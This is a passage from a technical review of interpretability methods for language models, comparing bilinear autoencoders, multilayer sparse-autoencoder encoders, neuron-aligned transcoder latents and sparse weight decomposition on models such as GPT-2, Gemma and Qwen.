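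0.2 + 0.5t + 0.2t²

and it explains 97 percent of the variance. For ReLU(t − 2), which is active on only about 2 percent of inputs, the best quadratic explains just 35 percent. A quadratic is therefore a good substitute for neurons that are active about half the time and a bad one for rare, selective neurons. Language models have many rare features, and their activations are not Gaussian, so the result for digits says little about them. Belrose and Rigg's formulas for gated layers would apply to a SwiGLU layer in a language model, but they report no such test.

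### Autoencoders with quadratic latents

More recent work puts quadratic latents into autoencoders. *PolySAE* kept an ordinary encoder and added products to the decoder. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, instead gave each latent the activation

f_i = (l_i · x)(r_i · x)

and trained the latents to reconstruct all products of two entries of x. A vector with 1,000 entries has a million such products, but training never has to list them. If B is the matrix that turns the products into the latent activations f, and its transpose is the decoder, the squared error is

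fᵀ(BBᵀ)f − 2fᵀf + ‖x‖⁴

Each entry of BBᵀ is just (l_i · l_j)(r_i · r_j), so the error follows from the activations and the weight vectors.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied a more general version to Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open language model. They compared latents that square a single reading, latents that add up a few weighted squares, and latents with no limit on the number of squares. At every layer they tested, error was highest with single squares and lowest with no limit. Most latents that add up a few squares needed at most five dimensions, while the unrestricted latents used nearly all the dimensions.

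The middle group is attractive for features that occupy a curve or a surface. If a model places digits on a circle, one latent that computes x_1² + x_2² can identify the whole circle, while each ordinary latent would cover only part of it. But this latent has the same activation for every digit, so an analyst has to plot the two-dimensional subspace to see which digit is present. Dooms and colleagues built a viewer for this purpose. One latent is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on other uses of "for", and another responds to years.

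Reconstructing products also loses the sign of x, because x and −x have the same products. Dooms and colleagues see this as an advantage when one concept occupies both ends of a line, where an ordinary autoencoder would need two latents. But opposite ends can also represent different features. In the earlier superposition example, h = f_1 − f_2, a latent that depends only on h² doesn't show whether f_1 or f_2 is active.

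They also prove that, in high dimensions, squared latents exceed a given threshold far more rarely than linear ones. This comes from comparing unequal thresholds on the reading. A squared latent exceeds 0.5 only when the reading exceeds 0.71 in size, whereas a linear latent needs a reading of only 0.5. If both need 0.71, the squared latent is active twice as often, because it responds to both positive and negative readings.

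Individual latents were unstable. Autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty agreed on 15 to 50 percent of their latents by the measure Dooms and colleagues used. When the penalties were similar, however, the autoencoders agreed on over 90 percent of the space their latents span. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing a latent changes the model's behavior as the latent's description predicts.

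These autoencoders describe activations, not the step from an MLP's input to its output. A sparse transcoder with quadratic latents could represent a product of two features with one active latent, while a ReLU transcoder needs up to six. None of these works trains a sparse quadratic transcoder. The closest experiment is Oldfield and colleagues' Mixture of Decoders with gated hidden units, but those units are dense.

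### Thresholds, rotations and stacked layers

A bilinear unit is zero only when one of its readings is exactly zero, so almost all units in a bilinear layer are active on every token. The layer's readability therefore has to come from having few important eigenvectors instead of few active units. A bilinear unit also has no gate to shut it off, so it can produce a large output where a SwiGLU neuron's output would be near zero. A bilinear layer applies the same quadratic everywhere, whereas gated layers with ReLU apply different quadratics in different regions, which *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) describes as piecewise quadratic.

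Without a threshold, the layer can't suppress interference either. If it misreads an absent feature, the error carries over to that feature's product with any feature that is present, and these errors add up when many products feed one output direction. A purely bilinear layer can only represent pairs, but adding biases, as in (Wx + b) ∗ (Vx + c), also gives it linear and constant terms. Pearce and colleagues found that training often fails to make good use of them.

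Eigenvectors also need not match features, even when the quadratic is exact. Suppose an output is the sum of two unrelated products, x_1x_2 + x_3x_4. The eigenvalue ½ now occurs twice. Its eigenvectors could be (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which separate the two pairs, but (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are equally valid and mix them. Features in superposition cause a similar problem because eigenvectors are always at right angles and the feature directions are not. If an output is the sum of the squared readings of two features 60 degrees apart, the eigenvectors lie along the sum and the difference of the two feature directions, not along either feature.

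In their workshop paper, for example, Pearce and colleagues studied a one-layer model trained on children's stories. The model's top eigenvector for predicting "swim" responded both to phrases like "love to" and to mentions of putting on clothes, where the next word might be "swimsuit".

The output of two stacked bilinear layers is a polynomial of degree four, and each further layer doubles the degree. One can still trace an output back through the layers by treating every eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction of the layer before, but with d dimensions and n layers this produces dⁿ eigenvectors for each final output. For 2,560 dimensions and three layers, that is about 17 billion. Many of these may be negligible. In a two-layer digit classifier, each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. Still, Pearce and colleagues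 doubted that the full decomposition would be useful for realistic models, which also contain attention.

### What one linear step cannot infer

Sparse dictionaries can also fail because the encoder picks the wrong activations, even when the decoder vectors are right. Consider three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

At most two of the directions are on at a time, and their strengths are never negative. Every point in the plane then has exactly one correct description, because it lies between two of them.

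An encoder that reads each feature along its own direction works when only the first feature is on at strength 1. The readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU leaves 1, 0 and 0. But when the first two are both on at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both activations come out at half their correct value. Doubling the encoder weights would fix this case, but the first feature's activation would then be 2 instead of 1 when it is on alone.

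No other encoder vectors would work either. The first latent has to read 1 from d_1, from d_1 + d_2 and from d_1 + d_3, so its encoder vector must be at right angles to both d_2 and d_3. The only such vector in a plane is the zero vector. A bias can't replace the missing reading, because it doesn't change with the feature's strength. JumpReLU and TopK don't help, since an active latent still outputs its linear reading.

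O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove the general version for N features in a space of M dimensions, where M is smaller than N and at least two features can be on together. By linearity, a latent's reading for two features together is the sum of its readings for each alone. For every combination to be read correctly, each latent's reading must therefore be zero for every feature but its own. The table of readings is then an N × N diagonal matrix of rank N. But all readings pass through M dimensions, so the matrix's rank can't exceed M.

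A slower method can still find the right activations by searching for the best sparse combination on each input, if few enough features are on. An encoder instead learns one fast function for all inputs. Statisticians call this amortized inference, and the resulting loss of accuracy is the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

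The theorem requires exact answers for every allowed combination. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with older results in which simple encoders usually succeed on random data, so we can't use it to estimate how large the gap is in practice.

One additional layer closes the gap in the plane. If the input is (a, b), the strength of the first feature is exactly

ReLU(a + 0.58 |b|), with |b| = ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b)

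For d_1 + d_2, which is (0.5, 0.87), this gives 1, as it should.

### Multilayer encoders in practice

O'Neill and colleagues first tested better encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. The score was the average correlation between true and inferred feature strengths. When trained on the true strengths, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the usual single-step encoder. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods also had to learn the feature directions, the multilayer encoder inferred the strengths only slightly better than the standard one, but searching for the strengths separately on each input improved the score by over 10 percent.

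They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. To assess interpretability, they had GPT-4o explain and score 500 randomly chosen latents per method, much as Paulo and colleagues used Llama for their skip transcoders.

| | Standard encoder | One hidden layer | Search on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | about 18.6 |
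| Latents that are never active | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median interpretability score (F1) | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer was more accurate with fewer active latents, and its latents were easier to explain, although twice as many were never active. O'Neill and colleagues could not say why the scores were so much higher. They also did not tune the search well enough for a fair comparison and left newer variants such as TopK for later work.

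The usual objection to powerful encoders still applies even when their latents have better explanations: they can find features the model doesn't use. If an activation contains two features separately, an encoder with a hidden layer can learn a latent for whether exactly one of them is on, even if the model never computes this. GPT-4o might explain such a latent perfectly. O'Neill and colleagues consider simple encoders too restrictive because the activations themselves result from many layers of computation. But the model's next layer first applies a linear map to those activations, so a feature that takes an extra hidden layer to detect isn't directly available to it.

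The possible gain for large models is also uncertain. Engels and colleagues searched for better activations and removed little of the error, but using a better encoder during training might also have improved the decoder vectors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) lists finding an efficient method for tens of millions of latents as an open problem.

### A deep encoder inside a transcoder

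How the encoder computes its output may not matter much in an autoencoder, but it matters in a transcoder because the encoder does most of the computation that people want to understand.

In the extreme case, the encoder could be the original MLP followed by the encoder of a sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's output. Its latents would be sparse and as interpretable as the autoencoder's, and its error would be no larger, but the encoder would still contain the unexplained MLP.

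Adding even one layer to the encoder removes the fixed connections between latents that make transcoders useful. When a latent computed as ReLU(a + 0.58 |b|) is active, a small increase in b raises it if b is positive and lowers it if b is negative. An earlier latent that writes along b therefore has no single connection strength to this one, just as it had none through the neurons of the original MLP.

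One could instead use the stronger encoder only to identify the features in the MLP's input, and require a simple, readable map from those features to the output. A bilinear map between two dictionaries is one candidate, and Pearce and colleagues suggested in their workshop paper that combining eigenvectors with sparse autoencoders might produce a transcoder with sparse interactions. The encoder would then remove interference, and the map would perform the layer's own computation. Training would have to keep these roles separate, because an encoder that can remove interference can also compute an AND and output the result as if it were a feature of the input.

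## Using the layer's own neurons and weights instead

Even a replacement layer with the same form as the original may fail to recover its mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLPs to imitate an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, which is itself gated and has 10,240 neurons. A copy of the same width left only about 2 percent of the variance unexplained, but it reproduced just 73 percent of the original neurons. A neuron counted as reproduced if some neuron in the copy had similar input and output vectors. A copy with a quarter of the width reproduced 6 percent.

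If training a replacement layer can't be relied on to copy the original's mechanism, the obvious alternative is to analyze the neurons and weights the model already has. The full set of neurons has no error term, and it computes the way the model does because it is part of the model. The long-standing objection is that neurons are polysemantic.

Two results that Shabalin and Piotrowski cite suggest this is less of a problem than people assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al., 2026) applies attribution methods designed for transcoders directly to neurons. In some settings, the resulting circuits were as sparse and faithful as those built from latents. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye et al., 2025) treats neurons above a threshold as an autoencoder's latents, and these matched learned dictionaries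 on standard benchmarks.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's own tests support the same conclusion. In 113 tasks, they predicted properties such as sentiment or programming language from a single neuron or a single latent. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.07. They also asked a language model to sort text examples by the unit that had responded to them. The language model did about as well with neurons as with latents when the examples came from each unit's strongest activations, but it did worse with neurons when the examples covered the whole range of activations.

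### Latents that copy neurons

The scores are similar partly because many latents are rough copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder matches one of a neuron's two effective encoders and its decoder matches that neuron's output vector, with both cosine similarities above a threshold of usually 0.6 or 0.7. "Neuron-aligned latent" is a clearer name.

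Such matches are too close to be due to chance, since the best match among 20,480 random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space would have a cosine of only about 0.09. But a cosine of 0.7 is still far from a perfect match, because about half of the latent's squared length lies outside the neuron's direction.

With a threshold of 0.7, the shares across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were as follows:

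| Neuron-aligned share | First half of the layers | Second half of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Of all latents | 2–26% | 4–31% |
| Of active latents | 10–46% | 14–59% |

Aligned latents are active much more often than others, so their share of the activity is larger than their share of the latents. The paper's summary is that they account for over half of activations in late layers, but in the second half of the layers this was true of only seven of the 13 transcoders. Higher figures come from a looser threshold and a single layer, such as 83 percent at a threshold of 0.6, two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B.

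In attribution graphs, aligned latents made up about 40 percent or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers, but at most a third of the nodes in the first third. So even if neurons could replace latents in the late layers, replacing them in the early layers would need a separate argument.

### Which latents match the Jacobian

Aligned latents also account for nearly all of a transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity with the MLP's Jacobian is about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the aligned latents alone, but about 0.05 for the remaining latents.

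The rank limit doesn't explain this gap. About 30 of the 47 latents active on an average token at this layer are aligned by the 0.6 threshold, and 17 are not. The best possible cosine for 17 latents is at least √(17/30), or about 75 percent, of the best for 30, whereas the measured difference is sixfold.

Does a low score mean that a latent describes nothing real? Not necessarily. Take again the idealized layer that served to check Olah's argument about small singular values, in which ten active neurons share one feature. Neuron i reads f + n_i and writes g + m_i, with n_i and m_i serving other features. A latent for the shared feature would contribute gfᵀ to the Jacobian, while a copy of the first neuron would contribute (g + m_1)(f + n_1)ᵀ. If f and g have length 1, the scores depend on how long the other parts are:

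| Length of each n_i and m_i | Cosine of f with a neuron's encoder | Shared latent against the Jacobian | Copy of one neuron against the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the first row, the shared latent beats the copy and would count as neuron-aligned. In the last row, the feature is just as real, but it accounts for so little of each neuron's activity that the latent scores about as badly as the unaligned ones in Gemma. The measurement is therefore good evidence against unaligned latents meant to describe a few neurons working closely together, but weak evidence against latents for thinly spread features, some of which we would expect from superposition.

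Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that the test covers only first derivatives. It doesn't show how well a latent predicts the layer's response to a large intervention, and they ran it only on JumpReLU transcoders.

### Training the same transcoder twice

If a latent describes something in the model, retraining from different random weights should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders, identical except for their starting weights, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They called a latent stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

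| Width | Stable latents | Stable and neuron-aligned | Stable latents' share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 30% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 14% |

The widest transcoder has about 30 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about twice as many stable ones. About 91 percent of its latents that are aligned with a neuron recur in the other run, compared with roughly 1 percent of the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that its 22,000 stable latents are close in number to 20,480, the number of neurons counted once for each sign. The match is probably partly a coincidence, since fewer than half of the 22,000 are aligned with a neuron.

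The result depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents had about 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 were neuron-aligned. Something other than neurons makes the other tens of thousands recur, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract that only neuron-aligned latents correspond stably to something in the MLP.

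Short training may also contribute to the instability. The TopK transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, compared with eight billion for Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders. In a TopK transcoder of width 262,000, aligned latents ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, but unaligned latents had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, so many were still partly random. In a JumpReLU run, by contrast, most latents that were ever active had turned far from their starting directions, whether aligned or not.

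Starting weights can also create alignment. When Shabalin and Piotrowski set the initial encoders to neuron directions, the share of encoders with a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. Alignment after such a start is little evidence of what the encoders learned in training, and they accept that a definition based on weights is therefore not robust.

A latent can be meaningful even if it doesn't reappear in another training run. If the model represents a quantity along a curve, two runs can cover the same curve with latents at different positions. Both sets of latents would be usable descriptions, though few of them would match.

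### What neurons mix together

Some concepts are clearer in latents than in neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". The active neurons at layer 22 included one that responds to both "red" and "transparent", one that responds to colors in general, and one that responds to words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". All three respond to "red", but none responds only to it.

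One of their TopK transcoders had latents whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". The decoder of one such latent is roughly

0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colors) + two smaller terms

where each name stands for that neuron's output vector. This sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The latent seems to do what an analyst would otherwise do by hand, using the color neuron to decide which meaning of the first one applies. But it is a single example, and a public Gemma Scope transcoder had only neuron-aligned latents at the same place in its graph.

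Bigrams allow a more systematic comparison. The best latent for a bigram responds to the right phrase far more often than the best neuron does, but the information is also present in the neurons. A classifier that combined eight neurons from an early layer of Gemma 3 4B detected bigrams with an average AUC above 0.98, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for one neuron. The latents' advantage also depends on how they were trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the chosen latent's top example contained the bigram in 2.6 percent of cases with an ordinary TopK transcoder, and in 21.7 percent with a variant trained so that smaller subsets of the dictionary also work on their own.

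So transcoders can put a name to combinations of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open whether the model itself treats those combinations as units.

### A layer whose units are known

Nobody knows the right units in an ordinary language model, so when neurons and latents suggest different ones, there is no way to tell which are right. *Sparse Transformer* provides a reference for comparison by training a small model on children's stories with sparse MLPs from the start. Each MLP layer has 8,192 ReLU neurons and keeps only the eight largest activations on each token. The model's neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. In a detection test much like Paulo and colleagues', the sparse model scored 0.87 and the ordinary one 0.61, where chance is 0.5.

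The experimenters then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and looked for the latent closest to each neuron's true output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder's decoder. The transcoder still scored higher when its sparsity differed from the layer's. With four active latents, for example, the averages were 0.661 and 0.378.

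This is the best evidence that learning a computation recovers its units better than learning its outputs does. However, the conditions were unusually favorable to the transcoder. The target layer had the same form, width and number of active units as the transcoder, so suitable weights would have copied it exactly. It contained no gated products and no dense sums. The average was still only 0.709, and the shortfall must be due to training, since the transcoder could have represented the layer exactly.

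The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. In this model's 256 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random vectors to a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.27 with it. An average of 0.709 could therefore mean that the transcoder found 60 percent of the vectors perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest, or that it found all of them at an angle of 45 degrees.

A second experiment in the same model gives less support for explaining a layer through its neurons. A dense MLP with 1,024 neurons, trained to imitate the sparse layer, left about 8 percent of the output unexplained. For a typical neuron in this dense copy, 80 percent of its association with the sparse layer's neurons was spread over about 150 of them. One neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and two unrelated patterns. If the MLPs of large language models are compressed versions of wider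 sparse layers, as the superposition hypothesis holds, their neurons would be poor units of explanation. This experiment doesn't test that hypothesis, because the researchers imposed the compression.

### Splitting the weights into removable parts

An advantage of explanations in terms of neurons is that anyone can test them by editing the model itself. In Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 41 neurons that seemed related to apology and distress and multiplied their output vectors by −4. They then had users repeatedly reject the model's answers to impossible puzzles. The share of conversations that a judge model rated as clearly distressed fell from 66 to 31 percent, and scores on two general benchmarks did not change.

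Weight decomposition extends this idea to parts other than neurons. It writes a weight matrix as a sum

W = P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + …

and treats each part as a unit. Removing P_1 leaves W − P_1, which is a matrix the same model could have had. A claim that the model doesn't need P_1 on some input is therefore a claim about a possible edit of its weights, and making the edit tests it. Proponents can reasonably require this of any valid decomposition. Transcoder latents don't meet the requirement. To subtract a latent's contribution from an MLP's output, one would generally have to add a hidden unit to the MLP, because no change to the existing weights has that effect.

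The requirement rules out a good deal, but it doesn't single out one decomposition. A matrix that copies two numbers is the sum of a part that copies the first and a part that copies the second. It is equally the sum of a part that carries their total and a part that carries their difference:

| Entries of the matrix | Copy both | = carry the total | + carry the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, −½ |
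| Second row | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | −½, ½ |

Both splits are exact and every part in them can be removed, so choosing between them takes another criterion. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition chooses. The method requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that each input need only a few of them, and that each part be simple. If one of the two numbers is usually zero, the first split needs one part on most inputs and the second needs two, so the method favors the first.

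VPD, a successor for language models, trains a separate network to predict which parts matter on a given input. This reintroduces a familiar problem, because the list of parts doesn't explain that network's computation.

### Sparse weight decomposition against transcoders

Yan and colleagues propose a simpler method that needs no such network. It approximates a weight matrix by a product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each unit consists of one column of A and one row of B, so it connects a limited set of inputs to a limited set of outputs. The units have no threshold, and in general all of them are active on every token, so only the connections are sparse. To get a small circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their effect on a task, keep the top ones and fix the others at their average activation.

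The main comparison uses the matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that maps the activations of 3,072 neurons to the 768 entries of the residual stream. At nearly equal prediction loss, the decomposition needed about 16,000 tokens of text, while the transcoders needed about two million. On four tasks, including choosing the right pronoun and choosing a number greater than an earlier one, the decomposition also preserved the model's behavior with fewer edges (nonzero weights in the selected units) than the transcoders.

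The size of that advantage depends on whether one counts edges or units. In a version of the test that set unselected units to zero, the sparsest decomposition kept full performance on the number task with 12,303 edges, while a transcoder needed 184,320. Each latent in that transcoder has 3,072 encoder weights and 768 decoder weights, so the transcoder's circuit contained 48 latents. The decomposition has about 768 edges per unit, so its circuit would contain about 16 units of average size. The fifteenfold difference in edges therefore combines a factor of about five from sparser vectors and a factor of about three from fewer units. The decomposition was also less accurate here, raising the model's loss by 0.008, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder.

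Sparse wiring seems to matter in its own right. Yan and colleagues built exact decompositions of the same matrix from its singular vectors and from random directions. Both of these dense decompositions needed more edges, though they were sometimes competitive in the number of units.

The choice of target favors the decomposition more than the counting does. The output matrix is a linear map, which a product of two matrices can represent naturally, but a transcoder needs many active latents to represent it. Yan and colleagues also compared the methods on the whole MLP, which is what transcoders normally replace. There the decomposition factorized both of the layer's matrices and kept its GELU, and the results were mixed. When they removed each method's circuit, the decomposition often needed fewer edges to produce a given drop in performance. The transcoder was competitive in several of the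 tests that kept only the circuit, and in several that counted units.

Fewer edges don't guarantee a clearer explanation, because the units of the output matrix read from individual neurons and so mix whatever those neurons mix. Yan and colleagues had a language model use unrelated text to describe six highly ranked units from the number task. Four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements, one punctuation, and one species names.

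They also tested a single unit as a guide for editing the original matrix. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the model's preference for "down" over "left" by 0.2, from 3.3. It hardly affected seven unrelated prompts, and disturbed them less than an edit based on a randomly chosen unit. An edit based directly on the layer's activation on the prompt did better still and required no decomposition.

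In the whole-MLP version, the first matrix's units feed into the GELU. Yan and colleagues found that the units interact there, so the effect of removing two of them is not the sum of the effects of removing each. An analyst can list what every unit reads and writes, but still has to work through 3,072 nonlinear neurons to learn how the units act together.
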